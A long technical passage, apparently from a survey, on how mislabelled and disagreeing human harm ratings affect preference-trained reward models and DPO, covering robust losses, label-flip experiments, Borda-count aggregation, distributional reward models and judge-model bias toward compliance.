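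The drawback of the sigmoid loss is that it preserves only the ranking of responses, not how strongly raters prefer one over another. The loss on a pair keeps falling as the reward gap grows, whether 51% or 99% of raters prefer the refusal. Nishimori and colleagues prove that a correctly ranked reward is enough to improve a language model over its starting point, but they don't establish by how much. The size of the gap matters for harm because it determines how strongly training suppresses a bomb recipe compared with a slightly careless answer.

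The sigmoid loss also gives little weight to labels that the reward model already contradicts. At a reward gap of −6, its gradient magnitude is about 0.002, compared with nearly 1 for the ordinary loss. This limits the effect of random labelling mistakes. But if the model is wrong, it would also limit the effect of correct labels from the few raters who noticed the danger in the painkiller answer.

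### Why one flip rate fits harm labels badly

Label smoothing and robust DPO both need a value for the flip rate e, which can't be determined from the labels on a pair. If 73% of raters prefer an answer, the true reward gap could be 2 with 20% flips or 0.99 with none. Chowdhury and colleagues assume that e is known and suggest choosing it in practice by cross-validation, which tests several values on data held out from training. If the held-out labels contain the same errors, though, cross-validation selects the value that best predicts the labels with those errors.

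Agreement scores are consistent with a wide range of error rates. In Anthropic's 2022 check, researchers and crowd workers disagreed on 37% of comparisons. If the researchers were always right, the workers' error rate was 37%. If both groups erred equally often and independently, it was about 25%, since 2 × 0.245 × 0.755 is 0.37. If the groups had different standards, it could be close to zero. For a pair on which 70% of raters agree, the robust loss with an assumed error rate of e = 0.245 is minimized at a predicted preference of 89%. With e = 0.37, the corrected preference would be 127%, which is impossible, so the loss keeps pushing the two responses' rewards apart without limit.

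Robust DPO can therefore treat raters as unanimous when they actually disagreed. In the heroin example, four of five raters thought the refusal was less harmful. A developer who sets e to 0.2 treats the fifth rater's label as a mistake, and the corrected preference is (0.8 − 0.2)/0.6, or 100%.

Even a correct average mislabelling rate would be wrong for most individual pairs. The DisaBench raters agreed well about physical harm but hardly better than chance about pity. A single rate would overcorrect the labels on physical harm if it were set to suit pity, and would barely change the labels on pity if it were set to suit physical harm. On the painkiller pair, correcting with the dataset's average of 12.5% moves the gap from −0.41 to −0.55, because the loss assumes that most labels are right and so amplifies whatever most raters chose.

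Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, show the same problem in simulations where they knew the true preferences. They flipped 10% to 40% of labels, either at random or depending on a feature unrelated to the true preference. They measured both the total error in the learned preferences and the error in their direction, meaning which features count for or against an answer. With random flips, robust DPO cut the total error from 0.63 to 0.41 but left the direction error at 0.38, the same as ordinary DPO. It had restored the size of the rewards without changing which features they favoured. With feature-dependent flips, the direction error rose to 0.59 for both methods, and the best method in the comparison, the researchers' own, only reduced it to 0.57.

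Nishimori and colleagues point out that errors are often one-sided, as when a rater favors GPT-4's answers over an older model's regardless of quality. They argue that such noise is equivalent to random flips at the average error rate, because swapping the order of two answers reverses the label. But the average rate doesn't show which pairs are mislabelled. If GPT-4 gives the better answer in 80% of pairs, a rater who always chooses it is wrong 20% of the time overall, but 100% of the time when its answer is worse. Their proof requires error rates below 50% in each direction, so it doesn't cover this rater. A reward model trained on the rater's labels would learn to prefer GPT-4's style.

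Some methods give each pair its own flip probability. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a loss that treats a pair as ordinary DPO does when this probability is 0, ignores the pair at 0.5, and trains toward the opposite preference above 0.5. This would correct the painkiller pair if something identified its label as more likely wrong than right. The labels alone can't identify the error, because most raters chose the dangerous answer.

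Raters can supply some of this information by stating how strongly they prefer an answer. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, describe an earlier approach that replaces each label with a probability, such as 0.95 for "significantly better" and 0.65 for "negligibly better". This is label smoothing with e ranging from 0.05 to 0.35, which limits the reward gap to 2.94 when e is 0.05 and 0.62 when e is 0.35. Afsharrad and colleagues call these probabilities arbitrary and instead learn from the data how large a reward gap corresponds to each level of preference. With either method, a rater who missed the danger may report a strong preference for the wrong answer.

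### What happens when researchers flip labels on purpose

To measure the effect of wrong labels, researchers usually reverse a known share of the labels in a preference dataset and train on the result. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) ran an early experiment of this kind with models that are now small and old. They trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on human preferences and treated its scores as the truth. A 770-million-parameter language model wrote pairs of answers, the reward model labeled them, and they corrupted the labels before training the language model with DPO. They then used the same reward model to count how often the language model's answers after DPO beat its answers from before. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and giving helpful answers in Anthropic's dialogues, so the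 experiment didn't measure harm.

Below 30% noise, each additional 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% noise, but at 50%, where labels carry no information, it made the model worse. This pattern matches the formulas, in which the remaining signal is 1 − 2e. Raising the flip rate e from 10% to 20% removes a quarter of the remaining signal, while raising it from 40% to 50% removes all of it.

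Gao and colleagues also tried noise that was more common on pairs with a small reward gap. At the same overall rate, it did about as much harm as random flips but was easier to remove. Dropping the small-gap pairs improved the results, even though it discarded more than half of the data. This filter didn't help with random flips, which are equally common on pairs with a large gap. They calculated the gaps from the reward model they had defined as the truth, which a developer wouldn't have.

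Nishimori and colleagues found a much smaller effect. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for one pass over 20,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether the trained model's answers were more helpful than reference answers. Luo and colleagues ran a similar test with Qwen2.5-1.5B on 19,852 pairs from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labeled. They trained for two passes and compared each model with one trained by DPO on the unflipped labels, so a win rate of 50% means the flips did no damage.

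| Win rate (%) at a flip rate of | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nishimori and colleagues, against reference answers* | | | | | |
| DPO | 84.5 | – | 81.8 | 81.5 | 79.6 |
| Label smoothing | 84.3 | – | 80.8 | 80.6 | 79.7 |
| Robust DPO | 84.4 | – | 81.6 | 81.0 | 79.7 |
| Sigmoid loss | 85.8 | – | 84.4 | 83.9 | 82.1 |
| *Luo and colleagues, against DPO on unflipped labels* | | | | | |
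| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 | – |
| Label smoothing | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 | – |
| Robust DPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 | – |
| Reliability-weighted DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 | – |

Part of the difference comes from the choice of opponent. A model that already beats its reference answers 84.5% of the time can get noticeably worse and still win most comparisons. If win rates follow the Bradley–Terry formula, a model whose win rate fell from 84.5% to 79.6% would beat the model trained on unflipped labels about 42% of the time. That loss is still smaller than the one Luo and colleagues measured at a lower flip rate.

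The starting model also matters, because Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had already learned to answer helpfully. Nishimori and colleagues don't list its win rate before preference training, so the 79.6% might preserve most of what DPO added or very little of it. They also flipped no more than 40% of the labels, the level at which Gao and colleagues saw the steep decline begin. The Anthropic labels contained plenty of disagreement before anyone flipped them, so the first column doesn't show what clean labels would achieve. In Gao's experiment, the labels at 0% noise agreed perfectly with the grader.

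More passes over the data probably make flipped labels more harmful, because the model has more chances to memorize them. Nishimori and colleagues also trained small image models for 100 passes to tell which of two handwritten digits was larger. With 40% of the labels flipped, accuracy fell from 89.8% to 58.3% with the ordinary loss and from 91.2% to 68.8% with the sigmoid loss.

The evidence on robust DPO is mixed. It did best in an experiment that fits its assumptions almost perfectly. Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using a sentiment classifier to supply the true labels. They removed pairs with similar scores and flipped 40% of the remaining labels at random. Robust DPO reached an average score of 0.99, the same as training on clean labels, while DPO reached 0.88 and label smoothing 0.83. When they trained a separate reward model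 and then used reinforcement learning, the robust loss led to a score of 0.94 and the ordinary loss to 0.78. Luo and colleagues found that robust DPO recovered only part of the performance lost to flipped labels, even when they set its flip rate to the true value.

Nishimori and colleagues also gave robust DPO the true flip rate and found no benefit, but their result is hard to interpret. The formula in their appendix adds the reversed loss where Chowdhury and colleagues subtract it. If their code did the same, they tested label smoothing multiplied by a constant. Their printed formula for label smoothing also has its two weights swapped, which would train the model toward the rejected answers. The scores rule that out, so at least one of the formulas is a misprint. The sigmoid loss doesn't have this problem with its formula. Its gain of 2.5 points over DPO at 40% flips is modest, but the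 gains at 20% and 30% are about the same size. It also beat DPO with no added flips, so some of its advantage may not come from correcting them.

Luo and colleagues' reliability-weighted DPO gives each pair a weight between 0 and 1. A pair keeps its full weight of 1 if the language model's ranking matches the label or contradicts it only mildly. The weight falls as the contradiction grows, and at a weight of 0, training treats the label as reversed. The resulting models beat DPO on unflipped labels at every flip rate. However, a high win rate doesn't show that a method found the errors. Reliability-weighted DPO reduced the weight of only about 30% of the flipped pairs, along with 11% to 13% of the correct ones. PLC-DPO, a competing method, reached nearly the same win rates while spreading its corrections evenly over correct and flipped pairs.

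None of these experiments tests the errors that matter most for harm. Random flips are independent of the text, so a reward model can average them out, and judging helpfulness wouldn't reveal whether training had made one rare kind of dangerous answer more likely. A more relevant test would flip labels based on content, for instance on answers whose danger takes expertise to recognise, and then measure how often the trained model gives such answers.

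### Is 39% of Anthropic's data mislabeled?

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, try to find suspicious labels by comparing each item with similar ones. Their method, SelectiveRM, matches labeled answers to the reward model's predictions. A match carries a high penalty if the two texts differ in meaning or if the label differs from the prediction. Optimal transport finds the matching with the lowest total penalty. Matching everything would mean accommodating the wrong labels too, so the method leaves the share with the highest penalties unmatched, and training ignores it. An answer labeled safe that closely resembles many answers labeled unsafe is likely to drop out.

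The researchers tested this on single-answer labels, including the severity of harm in PKU-SafeRLHF, after flipping 20% of them at random. The mean squared error on unflipped test labels fell from 0.089 with ordinary training to 0.057. They then used the reward models to train language models and had DeepSeek-V3 judge the safety of their answers to prompts designed to defeat safety training. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of safe answers rose from 72.7% to 74.5% on HarmBench, from 21.7% to 26.8% on FFT and from 65.8% to 68.4% on DAN. For LLaMA2-7B, the gains were between 1.2 and 3.6 percentage points. This is rare evidence that handling label errors can make a language model safer, but the gains are mostly small and the errors were again random.

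Pan and colleagues choose how much data to leave out by estimating the share of wrong labels with Cleanlab, a software library for finding label errors. It flagged 125,334 of 321,600 items (39%) in HH-RLHF, 48% in SHP (comparisons of Reddit comments), 6% in UltraFeedback, 4% in HelpSteer and 1.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF.

Cleanlab's standard method trains a classifier on part of the data and uses it to predict the remaining labels. It flags an item if the classifier gives the opposite label a probability at least as high as the average for items that carry that label. A flag therefore means the item's label is unlikely according to this classifier. If two labels are equally common and the classifier has learned nothing, the method will flag about half of the items. Flag rates of 39% and 48% may mostly show that the labels were hard to predict.

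Some of the labels that Cleanlab flagged in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data were probably correct as comparisons. The 321,600 items are about twice the number of pairs in the dataset, so each item is presumably one answer, labeled good if the worker chose it and bad otherwise. But the audit by Chehbouni and colleagues found that many of the chosen answers were harmful and had won only because the alternative was worse. A classifier that sees such an answer by itself should label it bad, and Cleanlab would then flag the worker's label as an error. The three datasets with low rates of flagged labels started from ratings of single answers, which avoids this problem. Pan and colleagues ran their experiments only on those three, so they didn't test whether removing the flagged items from HH-RLHF would help.

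Older estimates of label noise are based on disagreement. Gao and colleagues collected figures from earlier papers and concluded that 20% to 40% of the pairs used in training are noisy. For crowd workers on one general benchmark, the range was 19% to 37%, and the figures for AI raters and reward models were broadly similar. These figures measure how often a label differs from someone else's, such as an expert's, so they equal the error rate only if the other person is always right.

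Better software can't fully correct for mislabelled pairs. Luo and colleagues prove a limit on how well anyone can detect a flipped label from one label per pair, even if they know the true rewards. If a label is equally likely to be flipped or not, even the best guess is wrong with probability 1/(1 + exp(gap)), where the gap is the difference between the two answers' true rewards. That is 12% for a gap of 2 and 27% for a gap of 1. Raters sometimes honestly prefer the lower-reward answer, and their labels look the same as flipped ones. With 20% of labels flipped and a gap of 1, about 60% of the labels that favor the lower-reward answer are honest choices. Identifying every flip among 20,000 pairs would take gaps of around 10, at which only about one honest choice in 20,000 favors the lower-reward answer.

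Errors that many raters share are even harder to find, because they look consistent. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail when wrong labels follow a systematic pattern. The method compares each label with its neighbors, so if a dataset contains many answers like the one about the painkiller and 60% of their labels are wrong, the correct labels will look out of place. The method would then tend to discard the judgments of the raters who noticed the danger.

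## What does a single reward learn when raters hold different standards?

Raters can hold different standards even when every label correctly records its rater's preference. A loss that corrects for flipped labels then has nothing to correct. But a reward model gives each answer only one number, so training has to combine the raters' standards. Bradley–Terry training combines them with a voting rule called the Borda count, even though nobody chose that rule.

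### An election among three answers

A third answer to the heroin question could give answer A's safety advice without the injection technique. This is the partial answer, A is the full answer, and B is the refusal. In an invented population, 55% of raters rank the answers full, partial, refusal, from best to worst. The other 45% object to the technique and rank them partial, refusal, full. The table shows the share of raters who prefer each row's answer to each column's.

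| | Full | Partial | Refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| Partial | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| Refusal | 0.45 | 0 | – | 0.45 |

The full answer beats each rival by 55% to 45%. The Borda count adds up each answer's support against all its rivals. It ranks the partial answer first instead, because everyone prefers the partial answer to the refusal.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a reward model trained on such comparisons ranks the answers in exactly the order of their Borda counts. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. Here, the hidden context is which of the two groups the rater belongs to. The theorem has four conditions:

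- Every pair of answers is equally likely to come up for comparison.
- The number of labels is unlimited.
- The reward model can give each answer any reward, independently of the others.
- Training minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss and reaches a minimum. A small penalty on large rewards guarantees that one exists.

The proof uses the fact that, at that minimum and ignoring the small penalty, the model's predicted wins for an answer against all its rivals add up to the wins raters gave it. Raising an answer's reward raises its predicted wins against every rival, so an answer with a higher total needs a higher reward.

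In the example, the fitted rewards are 0.53 for the partial answer, 0 for the full answer and −0.99 for the refusal. They reproduce the three totals but not the individual comparisons. The reward model predicts that 63% of raters prefer the partial answer to the full one, when only 45% do, and more data would not correct this error. If a language model starts out giving the three answers equally often, training on these rewards with β = 0.5 makes it give the partial answer 72% of the time, the full answer 25% and the refusal 3%.

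Random flips shrink the gaps but leave the ranking unchanged, as they do with two answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that DPO has no theory of whose preferences count, so it doesn't avoid the problem either.

Real reward models don't meet the third condition, because the same parameters score every answer to every prompt. In a small synthetic test, Siththaranjan and colleagues found that the learned rewards closely followed the Borda count anyway. But *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof that the guarantee can fail badly when the reward must be a weighted sum of fixed features. Such a model can rank an answer that every rater prefers below the alternative. The theorem therefore describes what training tends to do, but it doesn't guarantee how a real reward model will rank any particular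 pair of answers.

### The refusal decides the winner

If the developer leaves refusals out of the comparisons, raters compare only the full and partial answers, and they prefer the full answer 55 to 45. The learned reward for the full answer is then 0.20 higher, and the same training now leads the language model to give that answer 60% of the time, even though no rater's preferences have changed.

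Halpern and colleagues state a more general version of the theorem, in which the developer can draw the answers to be compared from any mix. An answer's Borda count is then its average support against an answer drawn from that mix. In the example, the partial answer wins if refusals make up more than 10% of the mix, and the full answer wins if they make up less.

Near-duplicates can push the mix across such a threshold. Suppose a prompt has eleven full or partial answers and one refusal. Refusals are then 8% of the mix, and a full answer has a higher reward than a partial one. Adding a reworded copy of the refusal raises the share of refusals to 15%, and the partial answer then has the higher reward. Language models produce many paraphrases of the same reply, so this could easily happen by accident. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many close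 neighbors, but its effect depends on how the developer measures closeness.

Taking a majority vote on each pair before training also changes which answer gets the highest reward. The full answer now does, because it wins both of its votes. Halpern and colleagues identify this as the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many of these majority votes they win.

### Is the partial answer a fault or a fair compromise?

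The case for the partial answer is that nobody ranks it last, while 45% of raters rank the full answer last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favoring broad acceptability over strong support from a narrower group. That has some appeal for questions of harm, where a developer may care more about avoiding answers that many people find unacceptable than about giving a small majority its first choice. Critics object that the rule favors bland answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also lists the rule's failure to respect majorities among the defects that reward models inherit.

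A moderate answer can still be unsafe. In a reversed version of the example, 55% of raters rank the answers refusal, partial, full, and 45% rank them partial, full, refusal. A majority now prefers the refusal to each of the other answers, but the partial answer still wins the Borda count, 1.45 to 1.10. If the request is for something dangerous and the partial answer contains the one step that is hard to find elsewhere, the partial answer carries most of the risk of the full one.

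The compromise seems reasonable in the heroin case, but its dependence on the refusal is hard to defend. In the original example, nobody ranks the refusal first, and including it gives no information about which of the other two answers is better. Yet including it determines which of those two scores higher, so whoever sampled the answers made that choice, probably without knowing it.

Nash learning from human feedback avoids this dependence. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes the training as a game between two language models, where the solution is a model that no other model can beat on average in raters' comparisons. In the example, the solution always gives the full answer, whether or not refusals are among the options. But the method doesn't reconcile the two groups, because 55% of raters get their first choice and the other 45% get their last.

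Both approaches also ignore how strongly people feel. Suppose half of the raters consider an answer 3 points better than a refusal and the other half consider it 1 point worse, so it is 1 point better on average. If the first half instead consider it 1 point better and the other half 3 points worse, it is 1 point worse on average. The labels split 50–50 in both cases, so no method can distinguish the two cases using single comparisons. This matters for harm if a minority would suffer badly from an answer that most people find slightly convenient.

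According to Siththaranjan and colleagues, the learned ranking does match the ranking by average utility when raters' departures from the average are independent across answers and have the same distribution for every answer. Harm labels probably don't meet the second condition, since raters agree much more closely about a bomb recipe than about injection advice.

Several judgments from the same rater would reveal more than a single judgment. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per rater can be enough to recover the mix of preferences in a population, under certain assumptions about how answers are related. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result that requires rankings of three or more answers. Asking the same rater about the same pair again would also help, because it distinguishes an indifferent population from one split into two firm camps.

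A ranking also doesn't record how many of the answers people would accept. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in Malaysia to judge answers to 107 prompts on divisive local topics. Three people judged each prompt, marking each of its three answers as acceptable or not. For 79% of prompts, a majority accepted at least two answers, so a method that keeps a single winner would discard at least one answer that most of the prompt's raters accepted. However, participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had done so at random, the figure would have been about 80%. The study supports the claim that people often accept several answers, but the 79% doesn't show that the discarded answers reflect distinct cultural views.

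### An incentive to misreport

Under the Borda count, raters can sometimes get a better result by lying. In the original example, the 55% who want the full answer lose to the partial answer, which they honestly rank second. If they all claim to prefer the refusal to the partial answer, the partial answer's total falls from 1.45 to 0.90, and the full answer wins with 1.10. The full answer would still win if only just over 35% of all raters lied, which is about two-thirds of those who want it. Their false harmlessness labels would look like sincere caution.

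Siththaranjan and colleagues take this incentive from voting theory and don't report any rater acting on it. Paid raters seldom know which other answers are in the dataset or how other raters will vote, and they gain nothing from the finished model's behavior. The risk seems greater when training uses feedback from a product's own users, because they have a stake in the result and can organize.

### Rewards with a spread

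A distributional reward model predicts a range of rewards for each answer. The spread is meant to show how much the answer's value varies between raters, and should remain even with unlimited data. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose two versions.

The mean-and-variance model predicts a bell curve for each answer, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If a rater prefers answer a to answer b, the loss is

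L = −log Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose the full answer has a mean of 1 and the refusal a mean of 0. If both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts that 92% of raters prefer the full answer. If the full answer's standard deviation is 2, the prediction falls to 69%, although the means are the same.

The categorical model chooses n evenly spaced reward values, u₁ to uₙ, and predicts a probability for each. Its loss is

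L = −log Σᵢ Σⱼ p(uᵢ | a) p(uⱼ | b) × [1 if uᵢ > uⱼ, ½ if uᵢ = uⱼ, 0 if uᵢ < uⱼ]

The double sum is the probability that a value drawn for a exceeds a value drawn for b, with ties counting half. This version can represent two camps of raters by putting half of the probability near the bottom of the scale and half near the top, whereas a bell curve has only one peak.

The model can learn a spread of scores from one label per comparison because the same kind of answer appears in many comparisons. An answer that everyone considers mediocre loses to nearly all good answers and beats nearly all bad ones, while a divisive answer wins about half the time against both. The model can't learn this difference from a single pair, since doubling both the gap between the mean scores and the standard deviations leaves the mean-and-variance loss unchanged.

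Both losses also assume that a rater's opinion of one answer is independent of their opinion of the other, which is a poor assumption when the answers are similar. If both describe injection technique, a strict rater will dislike both, and raters may still agree about which is slightly better.

To measure hidden context across a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate

r² = Var(μ) / (Var(μ) + average σ²)

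Here, r² is the share of the variation in reward that the text of the answers explains. The researchers tested it on Anthropic's 2022 data, in which some labels concern helpfulness and others harmlessness. Because the prompt can reveal which criterion applies, they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite one. With the mean-and-variance model, r² was 0.89 for helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 for the mixture. With the categorical model, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both models detected the mixing, but for harmlessness labels alone, the first attributed 23% of the variation to hidden context and the second 47%. The measure can be used to compare datasets, but its absolute value depends heavily on the form of the model.

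In a safety experiment on the same data, ranking answers by a pessimistic estimate from each distribution instead of by a single reward made the reward models less likely to favor harmful answers. It reduced their accuracy in judging helpfulness only slightly.

### What do raters disagree about in ordinary preference data?

That experiment created its disagreement by mixing two known criteria. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied disagreement that arose naturally. It used individual ratings from two datasets whose creators had previously released only combined ratings. In MultiPref, four raters compared the two answers in each of about 10,000 pairs and said whether their preference was slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5, for about 12,000 pairs. The researchers treated a difference of 1 between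 the two answers' scores as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

A pair counted as contested if raters preferred different answers and at least one preference was significant. This applied to 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Agreement was low, with a weighted kappa of 0.27 in MultiPref and 0.39 in HelpSteer2. Weighted kappa treats a near miss as a smaller disagreement than a complete reversal. The public release of HelpSteer2 had left out the pairs with the most disagreement, so anyone who trained on it used data that overstated how much the raters agreed.

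Zhang and colleagues then read samples of contested pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair could have several causes.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Matters of taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
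| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| One refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
| Complying against refusing | 5% | 4% |

The remaining category, refusals because the model lacked an ability, accounted for 4% in each dataset. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences, not mistakes by raters. Their evidence is indirect, because they inferred the causes from the texts without asking the raters, and they agreed with one another only moderately about those causes (kappa just under 0.6). Little of the disagreement in the table concerns harm, especially in HelpSteer2.

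### Can a reward model tell which pairs are contested?

The researchers trained reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each dataset and tested them on 500 held-out pairs. A Bradley–Terry model trained on MultiPref's majority labels gave the answer it favored an average win probability of 0.79 on pairs where raters agreed, 0.80 on contested pairs, and 0.66 on pairs that most raters called a tie. The model had therefore learned to recognize answers of similar quality, but it favored one answer as strongly when raters held opposing strong opinions as when they clearly agreed. Training on every rating instead of the majority label made the model less confident but didn't solve this problem.

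The pattern was weaker for a model that predicted HelpSteer2 scores directly. Its average gap was 1.57 points on agreed pairs, 1.22 on all contested pairs and 1.34 on those where raters had significant preferences in both directions.

Zhang and colleagues tried to improve the mean-and-variance loss in two ways. First, they allowed a rater's opinions of the two answers to be correlated, with a higher correlation when more raters had called the pair a tie. With correlation ρ, the difference in reward has mean μ_A − μ_B and variance σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B. Second, they trained on the strength of preferences. A reward difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. The same cutoffs apply in the other direction. Training then moves the predicted share of each label toward the share of raters who chose it.

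Suppose the mean difference is 1. If its standard deviation is 0.5, the model predicts that 68% of raters slightly prefer A and almost none prefer B. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that 40% significantly prefer A and 23% prefer B, nearly half of them significantly. The older loss uses only which answer won, so a model trained with it can't learn from how strongly raters preferred that answer.

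For HelpSteer2, the researchers also trained a classification model that predicts what share of raters will give an answer each score from 1 to 5. They measured how divisive an answer is by multiplying the predicted share of 1s by the predicted share of 5s.

The test measured how well each method identified sharply contested pairs, those with significant preferences in both directions. These pairs make up 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2. AUROC is the probability that a method ranks a random contested pair as more contested than a random agreed one, so guessing gives 0.5. For reward models that predict a single number, a smaller gap between the two responses' scores counted as a sign of disagreement. Accuracy is the share of raters' choices that the model predicts correctly.

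| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.46 | 68.3% | 0.48 |
| Bradley–Terry, all ratings | 64.8% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 0.49 |
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 65.1% | 0.49 | – | – |
| Nemotron, 70 billion parameters | 63.8% | 0.40 | – | – |
| Mean and variance, 2023 loss | 53.3% | 0.55 | 57.4% | 0.57 |
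| Mean and variance, new loss | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| Classification | – | – | 65.9% | 0.65 |

All the single-number models scored below chance, including two much larger ones from other teams. The new distributional models scored between 0.58 and 0.65 and were about as accurate as the single-number ones. The 2023 loss did worse on both measures.

The comparison overstates the gain on MultiPref. A score well below 0.5 is still informative, because reversing the rule turns 0.40 into 0.60. Treating a large gap in Nemotron's rewards as a sign of disagreement would have worked almost as well as the new mean-and-variance model. The gain is more convincing on HelpSteer2, where reversing the rule would raise the single-number models to only about 0.52.

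Even 0.65 is modest for practical use. If the scores of sharply contested and agreed pairs follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the agreed pairs would catch only about 23% of the contested ones. If 15% of all pairs are sharply contested, about 29% of the flagged pairs would be contested, roughly twice the share in a random sample. The flags could help a developer decide where to buy extra ratings, but they can't replace those ratings.

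These figures also don't show how well the method would detect disagreement about harm. Raters in HelpSteer2 scored helpfulness, and none of the sampled disagreements involved a safety refusal, so a model could reach these scores by learning that people disagree about long answers and poems.

### Judge models favor compliance

Zhang and colleagues also tested a judge model on the same pairs, using a standard prompt for comparing general chat answers. In MultiPref, the judge picked a winner on 73% of pairs where raters agreed, 74% of contested pairs and 76% of sharply contested pairs, but on only 43% of pairs that most raters called a tie. Like the reward models, it could detect when two answers were similar in quality but not when raters disagreed about which was better.

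To see which answers benefit, the researchers examined contested MultiPref pairs whose prompts came from Anthropic's harmlessness data. When one answer complied and the other refused, the judge chose the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%, and called the rest ties. When both answers refused, the judge preferred those that offered more than a refusal. Refusals that encouraged professional help won 77% of their comparisons and lost 12%, while those that flatly stated an inability to comply won 22% and lost 71%.

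These results don't prove that the judge was wrong in any particular case, because a contested pair can be a 3–1 split, and some of the wins for compliance may match what most raters wanted. But a developer whose model declines whenever a substantial minority of raters sees danger will lose points for that policy. The judge was also assessing general quality, so the results don't show that a judge with a written safety policy would favor compliance too.

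The same bias appears in WildBench, a published benchmark that uses a judge model to score answers to real users' requests. Zhang and colleagues ran their classification model on answers from five leading language models and examined the 50 prompts it predicted to be most divisive, about 5% of the benchmark. In 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and WildBench's judge preferred the complying answer every time. Another eight prompts were ambiguous. One of the models asked the user for clarification in six of these, and that answer lost in five of the six. The researchers recommend removing such prompts from tests of general ability. That would make the scores fairer to cautious models, but a safety test can't drop its contested prompts so easily, because they include many of the cases in which the choice between refusing and complying matters most.

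### Deciding what to do with a wide spread

Reinforcement learning needs a single number for each answer, so a developer with a distributional reward model still has to reduce each distribution to one number. Using the mean ignores the disagreement. Leaving contested pairs out of training avoids favoring either side's labels, but the language model will still receive the heroin question, and its answer will depend on what it learned from similar requests.

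Another option is to use a low percentile of the distribution, which penalizes answers that some raters strongly dislike. The penalty applies to any kind of disagreement, so it could also discourage long answers or unusual poems. It doesn't always favor caution either. If some raters think refusing to help a man who will inject drugs anyway is more harmful than helping him, the refusal's scores will also vary widely, and it will be penalized too.

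The choice of percentile determines how much weight the strictest raters get. If the full answer has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, and the refusal has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the full answer gets the higher reward only at percentiles above the 25th. Better estimates of the two distributions would locate that crossover more precisely, but the developer would still have to choose the percentile.

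## Is it better to vote, to train on all the ratings or to model each rater?

A developer can choose a percentile only if the training data still contains the raters' disagreement. Many developers remove it earlier, when they convert each item's ratings into training targets. Suppose two of five raters call an answer unsafe and three call it safe. The second column of the table shows what each method passes to training. The third column shows the probability of "unsafe" that a well-fitted model would learn from many similar answers, each rated by five people from a pool in which 40% would say "unsafe".

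| Method | What training receives | Learned probability of "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | One label: safe | 32% |
| Consensus filtering | Nothing, because the raters disagree | 12% |
| Mean, rounded to the nearest label | One label: safe | 32% |
| One rating chosen at random | "Unsafe" with a probability of 40% | 40% |
| Every rating | Five labels: two unsafe, three safe | 40% |
| Soft label | One label: 0.4 unsafe, 0.6 safe | 40% |
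| Prediction per rater | Five labels, each with its rater's identity | A separate figure for each rater |

Majority voting pushes the learned probabilities toward 0 or 1. An answer that 10% of the pool considers unsafe gets a probability of 0.9%, so the model can hardly distinguish it from one that nobody considers unsafe. Consensus filtering distorts the probabilities more, and it also discards 91% of these answers, keeping only those on which all five raters happened to agree.

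With safe/unsafe labels, the unrounded mean and the soft label are the same number. On a graded scale they differ, because ratings of 1 and 5 have the same mean as two ratings of 3, but a soft label records the split.

### Why every rating and the soft label give the same result

Suppose k of n raters call an item unsafe, and the model gives "unsafe" the probability q. Cross-entropy loss charges −log q for each "unsafe" rating and −log(1 − q) for each "safe" one. With s = k/n, the total is

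−k log q − (n − k) log(1 − q) = n × [−s log q − (1 − s) log(1 − q)]

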